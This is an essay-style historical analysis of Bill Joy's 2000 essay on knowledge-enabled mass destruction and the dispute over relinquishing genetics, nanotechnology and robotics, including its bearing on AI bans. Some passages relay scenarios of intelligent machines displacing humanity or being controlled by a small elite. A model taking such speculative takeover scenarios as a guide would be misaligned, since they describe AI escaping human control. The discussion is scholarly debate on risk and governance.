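# Knowledge-enabled mass destruction: the dispute of 2000 over banning dangerous technologies, and its effect on thinking about AI bans

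## The dispute of 2000 and the terms it used

Knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) is mass harm that needs know-how but no rare materials or large facilities. The term comes from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put such harm within reach of small groups or even individuals, and that the only realistic answer was to give up some research. Other technologists and scholars replied over the following year. Most of them agreed that the dangers deserved thought but disagreed with his remedy. The argument has continued because Joy's "robotics" included intelligent machines, and people who worry about artificial intelligence have since had to ask whether anyone could ban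 it.

### Joy and the meeting of 1998

Much of the attention Joy got was due to his standing. He took an engineering degree at the University of Michigan in 1975 and then led the design, at the University of California, Berkeley, of a version of the Unix operating system that became a standard in teaching and research. According to Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, he left Berkeley in 1982 to help found Sun and became its chief scientist in 1998. He also helped develop the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. Markoff (2000) pointed out in the *New York Times* on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale, that warnings about runaway technology usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was an insider, and he had a cheerful cover article on computing in *Fortune* that same month.

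Joy dated his unease to an evening in the autumn of 1998. He had spoken at Telecosm, a technology conference, and was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Ray Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind, joined them. He and Searle had just been on a panel together, and they continued their discussion in the bar. Kurzweil held that technical progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle disagreed, because he thought robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was surprised to hear someone with Kurzweil's record describe them as a near-term possibility. Kurzweil also recalls the conversation in *The 21st Century*, where he places it at Lake Tahoe and, like Joy, says Searle was there.

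Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes a future in which people come close to immortality by joining themselves to machines. Joy thought it understated the risks. He was most troubled by a quoted passage whose writer supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can, and describes two possible outcomes. In one, people let the machines make the decisions and become so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. The reader learns only on the next page that the writer is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but found some merit in the reasoning of that passage.

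Joy found a similar warning in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* by Hans Moravec, a founder of the large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was South America, where mammals from the north displaced nearly all the native marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. In a wholly free market, Moravec thought, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He added that governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Joy took the worry to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who calmly replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

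The nanotechnology in the essay comes from Eric Drexler. His 1980s book *Engines of Creation* describes how machines called "assemblers" might build things by manipulating atoms. Drexler expected enormous good from them, including cheap goods of every kind and cures for most diseases. Joy enjoyed the book but put the subject aside because physicists told him that the technology might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's work and was dismayed at how little he remembered of a long section on dangers. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years. Those 20 years have passed, and nobody has built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described.

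### GNR, NBC and self-replication

Joy called his three technologies GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By genetics he meant genetic engineering. His main fear there was that somebody would create a "white plague", a phrase he borrowed from a Frank Herbert novel in which a biologist, maddened by grief, releases a disease that kills selectively. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Robotics covers intelligent machines in general. Joy expected that by 2030 people could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make an intelligent robot possible.

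Joy contrasted GNR with NBC, the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Governments had developed NBC weapons largely in military programmes, whereas companies were developing GNR almost entirely for profit. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large undertakings. Joy wrote of GNR that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". Biology belongs to both groups, and an engineered germ used to kill people is a biological weapon in either, but Joy expected more people to become able to make one.

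Self-replication is the ability of an organism, machine or program to make copies of itself that can also copy themselves. Photocopied pages, by contrast, cannot produce more pages. If each copy makes one more copy in every round, a single original becomes more than a million after 20 rounds, provided that materials and energy hold out. Joy gave this property more weight than any other. He argued that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where uncontrolled replication could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. With GNR, he expected it to cause damage in the physical world.

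In the "gray goo" scenario, self-replicating nanotechnology gets out of control. Drexler had imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything, outcompete real bacteria, and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The name is a sort of joke, since such replicators need not be gray or gooey and might win an evolutionary contest while being less interesting than crabgrass. Joy took the possibility literally and thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

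Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up the development of a technology or the pursuit of certain knowledge. Giving up knowledge was the more radical idea, because arms control ordinarily restricts what people may build or own. Joy wanted to prevent the worst technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which he believed had made the country safer. He did not list what should be given up, but at one point he wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", which could mean only a few. Kurzweil took him to mean broad fields such as nanotechnology, and proposed instead giving up only narrow, especially dangerous designs. Some of the dispute is therefore about how much Joy was asking for, which his wording leaves unclear.

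### Why nuclear weapons are easier to police

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. This requirement explains why Joy treated the bomb, despite its power, as the more manageable problem. A group may understand in outline how such a weapon works and still be unable to build one, because uranium has to be mined and then enriched in an industrial process, and plutonium has to come from a reactor. Mines, enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and hard to move, so governments can watch them and inspectors can count what goes in and what comes out.

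Joy named other features that made nuclear technology easier to control. Its civilian and military uses were reasonably easy to tell apart, so military research could stay in national laboratories with its results kept secret. Atomic tests were easy to detect, and instruments could readily measure radioactivity. Ideas have none of these features, and anyone can copy them without having to mine or refine anything.

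"Easier" is only relative, though, and the record of nuclear control is mixed. Joy himself wrote that the materials had been out of reach "at least for a time" and mentioned India and Pakistan as recent nuclear powers. Max More, one of his critics, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He agreed that nuclear technology was relatively easy to detect, but observed that governments had still failed to stop its spread.

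### The replies, 2000 to 2001

In April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a conference at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec all took part, as did the writer Kevin Kelly, who recalls the event in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. A mailing-list account, *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, describes two arguments, one about how fast machine intelligence would arrive and one about relinquishment. The computer scientist John Koza supported Joy on relinquishment, while Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle opposed Joy, with Kurzweil's support. By this account, the atmosphere was not contentious.

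John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published an early reply on 13 April, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They complained that Joy saw the technology clearly but not the social forces that steer it. They were unusually well placed to judge one of his fears, nanotechnology, because Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They thought nanoscale devices were possible in theory but useful ones were probably decades away.

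Max More, a philosopher and president of the Extropy Institute, followed on 7 May. The institute was an organisation of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. His essay, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), attacked relinquishment as unworkable and unethical. It is the angriest of the main replies and not always careful. More wrote that Joy overheard Kurzweil and Moravec in 1998, but Joy's own essay names Searle, not Moravec. Eleven days later, More's press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000) announced that Kurzweil and a growing number of transhumanists had joined the rebuttal.

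*Wired* printed readers' letters in its July issue, including one from Kurzweil. His full essay, *Promise + Peril*, came out on 23 October in the trade paper *Interactive Week*. Kurzweil (2000) said that he shared Joy's fears and often defended them against sceptics, but that abandoning broad fields would drive the work underground. He had made this argument in almost the same words in the July letter, and More had already credited him with the case against relinquishment in May. The last of the main replies, Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), was a longer version of their April article, published in a book edited by Peter Denning. It kept their original complaint and addressed self-replication more directly, arguing that any replicator depends on a material environment that can limit it.

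### How readers took it

The best evidence on the *Wired* letters is *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), which a critic of Joy posted to a mailing list on 14 June 2000. The critic counted 85 readers over about ten pages of letters. The critic had expected the magazine's optimistic readers to attack the essay harshly, and was disappointed that most of the letters were generally favourable. At the least they praised Joy and *Wired* for raising the subject, and many shared Joy's forebodings. The critic had no reason to exaggerate Joy's support, so the report is probably fair, but it is one person's impression of letters that the magazine's editors had chosen.

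Praise for the essay also did not always mean support for its remedy. The novelist Bruce Sterling, in a partly teasing tone, strongly approved of Joy's coming forward with a moral crisis. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that Joy's words would move political leaders. In his letter, Kurzweil endorsed only the narrow form of relinquishment. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, liked Kurzweil's framing and cautioned that a kind of relinquishment is probably bad if its enforcers must keep what everyone else gives up.

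Press opinion was more divided. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published the week the magazine came out, called the essay a landmark but doubted that Joy's system for verifying relinquishment was practical and that a robotic world would arrive in our lifetimes, or at all. The subtitle of *Joy, to the World*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, dismissed the essay as a "childish manifesto". Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually about whatever was coming next. Joy, interviewed for the same report, doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development.

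People kept discussing Joy's essay for months. In July Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, remarked on the buzz around it and on Joy's appearance on CNN. By October, Dixon reported, Joy was giving at least one talk a week, and people were comparing his essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

The two sides differed in temperament, but their dispute also rests on three questions of fact. The first is whether knowledge is enough to cause mass destruction, as the idea of KMD assumes, or whether the need for materials, equipment and practised skill is still an obstacle. The second is whether anyone can contain software once it exists. Joy regarded replicating programs as a nuisance, and Kurzweil thought that the world had coped well with computer viruses, but neither judgement settles what happens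 when the program is itself the dangerous technology. The third is whether a ban ends the work it forbids, slows it, or shifts it to people who pay less attention to the law.

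## Bill Joy's case: when knowledge is enough, stop seeking it

Joy's essay is part argument and part memoir, and he never sets out his reasoning in one place. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale work.
2. GNR will require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals and small groups will be able to cause mass harm with knowledge alone.
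3. Engineered organisms, nanoscale machines and robots can all replicate themselves, so one act or accident can do damage far beyond its starting point.
4. Companies are developing GNR for profit and under competitive pressure, and nobody can confine the work to state laboratories.
5. Defensive shields are either impossible to build in time or at least as dangerous as the threats themselves.
6. The only realistic course left is to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

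Joy's conclusion depends as much on his rejection of shields as on anything he says about knowledge, because a good enough defence would remove the need to give up research.

### Materials, knowledge and copies

Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons is not entirely sharp. He qualified it with the words "at least for a time", and his own short history shows that this time was brief for a determined state, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. The contrast still holds for small groups, which were Joy's main worry, because none has ever built a nuclear weapon. But it then depends on how long a barrier lasts and whom it stops. A barrier that only delays people can still be worth having, so on this reading relinquishment would not need to be perfect. That argument might have helped Joy, but he could not easily make it because he thought a single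 failure might end in extinction.

Joy's claim about GNR is a forecast, and he had recently made it more cautiously. In a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he said that the new technologies were "much more likely" to be small, portable and usable by small groups, which made them harder to control and therefore more dangerous. He asked for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become, but did not call for anyone to give up research. In his April 2000 essay, he stated flatly that GNR would not need large facilities or rare materials. The essay gives little justification for the firmer wording.

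Joy's claim that knowledge is enough is also about *using* these technologies, which somebody has to develop first. He expected intelligent robots because industry would be making powerful enough computers "in quantity" by 2030. He expected nanotechnology to advance because huge profits from molecular electronics would attract investment. In both cases, knowledge is enough only after factories have made the necessary equipment available to ordinary people. KMD therefore describes a late stage in a technology's development. At an earlier stage, the equipment may be scarce and expensive, and a government would have something physical to control, much as it does with uranium. Joy did not discuss this possibility.

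In an early 2006 talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy explained more fully how knowledge would spread. He said individuals were gaining access to mass destruction because the new technologies "tend to be digital". Once a laboratory has recorded a result as data, anyone with an internet connection can get it. This explains how instructions spread, but it does not show that the people who receive them can carry them out.

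On Joy's account, self-replication makes up for the small size of the group, because a few people who could not build a thousand bombs would need to build only one replicator. He assumed that it would keep copying itself outside the laboratory and that nobody would stop it in time. He cited a report in *Nature* by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, about a short protein fragment that can speed up its own synthesis, as a sign that self-replication might be more common in nature than biologists had thought. This is weak evidence of a danger to the biosphere, because chemists supply the ingredients in such experiments.

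Replication explains why Joy wanted to restrict respectable research as well as stop criminals. If copies multiply without further help, a careless scientist can do as much damage as a malicious one. Joy told the interviewer Casey Walker that a nation, a company, a group or an individual could cause disaster, with good intentions or bad, and that it might begin as an accident. Better policing of terrorists would not prevent accidents. Joy also warned that there might be no obvious last moment to stop. Proving the atomic bomb had taken a huge final effort, but the breakthrough to a replicator could come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

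### Why development would not stop by itself

Joy thought that profit would carry GNR forward, and complained that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. But his main example of momentum is a government project. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists at Los Alamos felt that work on the bomb should perhaps stop, since they had begun it for fear that Hitler would get one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing. He said the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons from the start, but Joy thought the likelier reason was that the first test was close. The physicists went ahead with the test even though Edward Teller had once calculated that it might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

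The story shows that able and well-meaning people may carry on after their original reason has gone, but not that companies are harder to restrain than governments. A state can license a company, inspect it or hold it liable, but it had no such power over a rival state's weapons laboratory. Joy dealt with liability only in a footnote, where he quoted David Forrest, who had written on regulating nanotechnology. Forrest argued that no developer could ever bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

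### The objection to shields

Joy considered two alternatives before he settled on relinquishment. One was to leave Earth, which he rejected because most people would have to stay behind and those who left might well take their problems with them. The other was to build a defence against each dangerous technology.

Joy began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the project, thought that local defences might, at vast expense, stop all but a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Joy left the reader to apply this to replicators. An imperfect shield would be worse against them than against missiles, because the few that got through could rebuild their numbers.

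Drexler had proposed a more ambitious shield, made of nanoscale machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a system from developing the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. His objection is reasonable, because a defence that is widespread, fast and able to destroy living things has most of the properties that make the threat frightening.

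Joy then extended the conclusion to genetics and robotics in two sentences. He wrote that "similar difficulties" applied there and that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to guard against. He gave no example, and the claim is doubtful for genetics. Vaccines and tests that detect outbreaks early are both shields against disease, and neither threatens the biosphere in the way that Drexler's machines might. Joy may have been right that defences would arrive too late or protect too few people, but that is a different objection, and more money and effort might overcome it.

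Joy also considered few alternatives. He did not ask whether ordinary laboratory safety rules might reduce the danger enough, or whether governments might slow some work without giving it up. He therefore claimed more for relinquishment than he had shown, which was that it was the only option left among those he examined.

### Ideas that anyone can copy

In the last step of his argument, Joy asks people to give up something they value. He accepted that open access to information was a "bedrock value" of his society and that attempts to restrict knowledge cause problems, but he argued that the danger of extinction was serious enough to reconsider open access. He relied on two estimates of that danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both figures are personal judgements, and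 Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of optimism.

Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied". He thought this made KMD possible, and his critics think it also means that a ban must fail, even if he was right about the danger. If people can freely share a dangerous design, a law against possessing it will be very hard to enforce, and the people most likely to ignore the law are the ones Joy feared.

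Joy wanted to act before dangerous discoveries were made. He wrote of ideas that "once they are out, they are out," but nobody can copy a design that does not yet exist. He thought a last chance to assert control was approaching fast. He regretted that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, had started some 15 years too late to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. A newspaper article of the time, *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, picked out acting before discovery as the most provocative part of his case. It quoted Paul Warnke, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who called arms control an "unnatural act" because it requires countries to tear down what they have built. It ought to be easier for countries not to build something in the first place, which is what Joy was asking of them.

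The same article objected that robotics and genetic engineering were already well under way. Joy himself had said as much about genetics, reporting that American regulators had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release and that more than half of the world's soybeans contained genes from other forms of life. In much of genetics it was too late to act before the discovery, but this was still possible for things that nobody had made, such as a replicating assembler or a machine with human-level intelligence.

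Timing is a further problem, because people can stop short of a discovery only if they know roughly where it lies. Joy's own description of research suggests that this would be difficult. He wrote that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger. If each advance is sensible when somebody makes it, there is no obvious one to forbid. Stopping early would mean giving up a good deal of harmless and useful work, but by a later stage the discovery might already have been made. Joy wrote that people might understand what to relinquish if they could first agree, as a species, on what they wanted. Every group would also have to keep to the agreement, because any one that continued could make the discovery for everyone. Joy knew this, and thought an arms race over GNR was perhaps the greatest risk.

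### Inspecting laboratories and cyberspace

Joy believed that checking whether everyone was keeping the agreement would be difficult but possible. His model was the work that governments and scientists had already done for the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties, though GNR would require it "on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to check both physical facilities and cyberspace. He did not explain what they would look for online, but presumably it would include designs, simulations and exchanges between researchers, since much of the forbidden work would consist of those.

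Joy argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. He also wrote that GNR does not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, so by his own rule a ban on GNR would be among the hardest to verify. An inspector who finds enriched uranium knows roughly what questions to ask, but an inspector in a biotechnology company would find equipment and skills that are as useful for medicine as for weapons.

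Companies would also resist inspection because they depend on trade secrets. Joy proposed making openness acceptable to them through "new forms of protection for intellectual property". He did not specify these protections, but a company that could rely on the law to protect its inventions would have less need to hide them from inspectors.

The rest of the scheme relied on conscience. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if doing so hurt them personally. He quoted Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Such a code is a sensible addition, because insiders can notice things that a visiting inspector would miss. But in Joy's account of Los Alamos, conscience failed under pressure, and Bethe did not make his appeal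 until 50 years after Hiroshima.

Whistleblowing also depends on colleagues, and the new danger in Joy's argument was a person working alone, who has none. The scheme makes most sense as a way to stop companies, university laboratories and other large organisations, where someone might speak up, from producing knowledge that an individual could later use. It would offer little protection once somebody had published that knowledge.

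Joy acknowledged that verification would "inevitably" create tension with personal privacy and commercial secrecy, and he expected strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action". But he did not say how much surveillance he would accept, who would carry it out, or what would prevent its abuse. Dixon (2000) noted in *Our Technological Future* that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment itself. Joy later said that this was deliberate, because solutions would have made the essay less striking. He published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay and wished that it had received more attention.

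### Where software stood in the argument

Joy, a programmer, gave software a surprisingly small place in his list of dangers. He considered runaway programs on computer networks a "nuisance" compared with the physical damage he expected from GNR. The machines he feared were robots that could make evolved copies of themselves and compete with people for resources. He found the programs of his own day so fragile, and so plainly unable to think, that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

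The claim that software is itself the hazard that nobody can contain is an easy extension of Joy's argument. A capable enough program would be knowledge that can act without a skilled person to apply it, and anyone could copy it as freely as Joy said people can copy ideas. It would need computers to run on, but no raw materials of its own. People who make this argument about AI use Joy's premises, but he did not draw that conclusion in 2000.

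Joy did become more worried about networks. He told *Wired* that people were simply lucky that nobody had yet sent out a virus to erase their disk drives (Reiss, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, 2003). In *The Coming Entanglement* (2012), a *Scientific American* podcast conversation with Danny Hillis, he said the internet was much less robust than most people believed. Its designers had meant it to have many spare routes, but economics had concentrated traffic in a few large hubs, and a small number of cascading failures could remove 80 per cent of its capacity. He and Hillis had been working a little on a simpler network that would keep running when the internet failed. Joy was worried that society depended on fragile systems, and he still did not describe a program that was dangerous because of what it could do by itself.

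### What Joy said later

Joy never withdrew his warning, but he changed his mind about the remedy. "I stand by everything I wrote," he told Reiss in 2003, and he dismissed most of the criticism as poorly considered. In the same interview, he said that he did not want government to impose the limits, because centralised strategies do not work. He wanted scientific communities to police themselves, with an oath and with encouragement from international organisations. When asked what would make scientists accept limits, he answered "Catastrophe." It is hard to see how scientific communities could run the inspections that he had called for three years earlier.

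By then he had also written two book manuscripts to follow the essay. The first was a warning, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second proposed solutions, but he held it back because he was not satisfied with them.

His view of privacy and freedom had shifted too. In the essay, he expected relinquishment to reduce people's liberty. In 2003 he argued that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties, because he feared governments would respond to terrorism with a police state. The two positions are compatible if a catastrophe would lead to harsher controls than prevention would, but Joy did not work out the comparison.

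Joy's position changed most clearly on defences. In October 2005, after scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, he and Kurzweil, his main opponent of 2000, wrote a joint article in the *New York Times*. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, quoted the article in *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*. The two men called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological threats. Each had moved towards the other's position, as Kurzweil now endorsed a narrow limit on knowledge and Joy endorsed developing defences.

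Joy soon backed the idea with money through Kleiner Perkins, the venture-capital firm he had joined, which raised 200 million dollars in early 2006 for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, including new vaccines, antiviral drugs and faster diagnosis. He could still object to Drexler's artificial immune system for the planet, since these measures were far more modest, but he had to abandon his broader claim that shields against genetic engineering would be as dangerous as the threat. He still insisted that defence was not enough. In his talk that year, he said that attackers have the advantage, because doing one bad thing is easier than guarding against all of them, and that society must still limit access to some information.

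In the same talk he said that trying to regulate the problem away "probably won't work". He wanted to make companies buy insurance against the catastrophes they might cause. A company with a risky product would have to persuade an actuary that it was safe, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the footnote of 2000, in which he had accepted that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. No insurer could bear it either, so the premium for the worst risks would have no upper limit and the insurance requirement would amount to a ban. The requirement also wouldn't stop terrorists, who worried him most, because they wouldn't buy insurance.

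Joy had also become less gloomy about extinction. When Huang (2006) asked in *How much do we need to know?* whether humanity would survive the next hundred years, Joy replied that he did not expect extinction in this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". In his essay, he had used the danger of extinction to justify limits on knowledge. He now had to justify them by lesser disasters, such as a deliberately caused pandemic. He still believed the limits were worthwhile and would greatly reduce the risk without hindering innovation much. He also wondered whether a perfect immune system would be a mistake even if people could build one, because a species that nothing can harm might stop evolving. This has little bearing on policy, since evolution of that kind takes far longer than any government plans for.

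By the 2012 conversation reported in Scientific American, Joy had come to doubt that a Hippocratic oath would work for people who manage systems too complex to understand. They cannot predict what their actions will do, and doing nothing also causes harm. He was talking about technology and the environment in general and did not mention GNR, but the same difficulty applies to a scientist who has sworn to avoid research with dangerous consequences and cannot tell which research that is.

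Joy has said little in public about AI itself. The blog Afflictor quotes a later interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which Joy, asked about the drawbacks of AI, answered, "I don't know how to slow the thing down." His most recent public appearance on these subjects seems to be a talk at Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025. The announcement by CSGE, a group of graduate entrepreneurs at the university, is titled *50 Years of Advancements* and still lists the *Wired* essay among his achievements. It also describes him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to the company Nodra.AI, and says the talk will include "some thoughts on managing technology".

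## Kurzweil, More and Merkle: broad bans push dangerous work underground

The main argument against relinquishment is older than Joy's essay. Drexler considered relinquishment in *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and rejected it. He argued that if only the democracies gave up nanotechnology, somebody else would develop it first, and that a worldwide ban would be very hard to verify. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead and build defences before anyone could build a dangerous replicator. He warned that replicators such as artificial bacteria could easily be too tough and fast to stop, but added the condition "at least if we make no preparation", which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in full in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

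Kurzweil, More and Merkle took up this reasoning in 2000 and added to it. The three made different arguments, some giving reasons to expect a ban to fail and others giving reasons to regret it if it succeeded. People often conflate these arguments under the word "underground".

### No single project to close

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that nobody could shut down nanotechnology because it has no central project. He described it as the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturisation across all technology, and as the work of "myriad projects with diverse goals". An engineer shrinking transistors and a chemist designing a drug carrier both contribute to it, even if neither has heard of assemblers. Unlike the Manhattan Project, nanotechnology has no single director or budget that a government could cut.

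This is a good reason to think that a ban on the whole field would be hard to define and expensive to enforce, but a weaker reason to think that the dangerous machines were inevitable. Kurzweil expected self-replicating nanomachines to be at least one decade away, and probably more than two. They still do not exist after 26 more years of miniaturisation, which shows that the trend can continue for a long time without producing them.

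Kurzweil also argued that the benefits and the dangers come from the same research. He quoted an unnamed "observer", who wrote that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich industrial economy, so nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. He named the observer as Kaczynski only after the quotation, as he had in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where the late disclosure had startled Joy. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were inseparable, but thought Kaczynski was wrong about the balance of good and harm. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the methods.

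But Kurzweil's own remedy, giving up particular designs while keeping the field, works only if people can separate at least some of the bad parts from the good. Freitas and Merkle point out that societies do this all the time. Anyone may buy mild medicines, stronger ones require a prescription, and some drugs are illegal for everybody. Societies restrict explosives by degree too, from highway flares through fireworks to nuclear explosives. The entanglement argument is therefore strongest against a ban on a whole field and weaker against narrower bans.

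Kurzweil also argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is a point about competition, since a company that stops alone loses its market to those that continue. If all of them stopped, none would lose its market to another, although everyone would miss out on the gains. Competition would tempt countries to break an agreement to stop, but it doesn't follow that an agreement they kept would ruin them.

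### Who carries on after a ban

Kurzweil wrote that abandoning broad areas of technology would push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and that terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have a monopoly on the expertise. He assumed that the researchers most willing to obey a ban are also the most careful. If so, a ban would leave fewer people doing the work, but those left would be more dangerous on average.

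His fellow critics were worried about governments. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor whom Freitas and Merkle quote, expected bans to lead to secret government programmes, often in rogue regimes, with unaccountable scientists and inadequate safety precautions. In its guidelines for nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute was concerned that a treaty might put the United States and other rule-following nations at a disadvantage against the rest. Unlike most terrorist groups, a government has money and laboratories, and it can also be a party to a treaty.

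Merkle, who helped invent public-key cryptography before turning to nanotechnology, gave the argument its strongest form. In an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment "is not effective at all" unless it is 100 per cent effective. If it is 99.99 per cent effective, he said, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will be the ones to develop the technology.

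Merkle argues against Joy from Joy's own premise that one replicator might be enough to destroy the biosphere. If so, a ban that stops every group but one has not removed the danger. By contrast, a law that prevented 99.99 per cent of burglaries would be a great success, because the harm from most crimes depends on how many people commit them.

Merkle's argument also assumes that the few people who evade a ban would be able to develop the technology themselves. Suppose that 10,000 people would otherwise work on assemblers and that a ban stops 99.99 per cent of them. Merkle's conclusion follows only if the one person left can do alone and in secret what the other 9,999 had not yet managed together. This might be true of a design already on the internet. But if the technology still needs decades of research, a ban with one defector might delay it for a very long time.

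Merkle's colleagues tended to assume, as Joy did, that a lack of knowledge would be the only obstacle to developing dangerous technologies. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, contrasted nuclear technology, which states can partly control by limiting access to fissionable materials, with mature nanotechnology, which could use carbon. The Foresight Institute's guidelines of 2000 stated that a 99.99 per cent effective ban "would result" in development by those who evaded it. The institute softened "would" to "could" in the 2004 version. Both versions add that there are reasonable arguments on both sides of the treaty question.

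### Defences need the same knowledge

More, Merkle and Kurzweil all held that a ban would deprive defenders of the knowledge they need. Freitas and Merkle set out the reasoning most clearly. They argue that relinquishment makes the world more dangerous because attempts to block research will fail, and will mainly slow the responsible groups who would have built defences. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a ban slows responsible groups the most. If a ban slowed attackers and defenders equally and eventually failed, it would have delayed both sides but left the balance between them roughly unchanged.

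Kurzweil (2004) made the same case in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, a later reply to calls for restraint. He wrote that giving up the pursuit of knowledge in broad areas would be the surest way to prevent defensive technologies. He complained that people who call for relinquishment imagine future dangers striking today's unprepared world. He expected that by the time anyone could release gray goo, there would also be "blue goo", police nanomachines that fight the bad ones.

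According to *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an attendee's account on Slashdot, Merkle said at the Stanford symposium of April 2000 that people needed more research to find out whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. When Joy later asked him which side biological weapons favour, Merkle was embarrassed and had no firm answer. The question matters because if attackers keep the advantage even when both sides know everything, spreading knowledge does not make anyone safer, and the argument from defence fails.

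Joy and his opponents moved closer on this point. In late 2000 Joy called Freitas's idea of a nanoscale shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. By late 2003 he wanted to do whatever was possible to "give the good guys a head start", a remark that Freitas and Merkle quote. Jacobstein, in turn, accepted a version of Joy's autoimmune objection, since skilled attackers might turn an artificial immune system against itself, but he thought the answer was to build layers of security into such a system and keep improving them.

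### More's two charges

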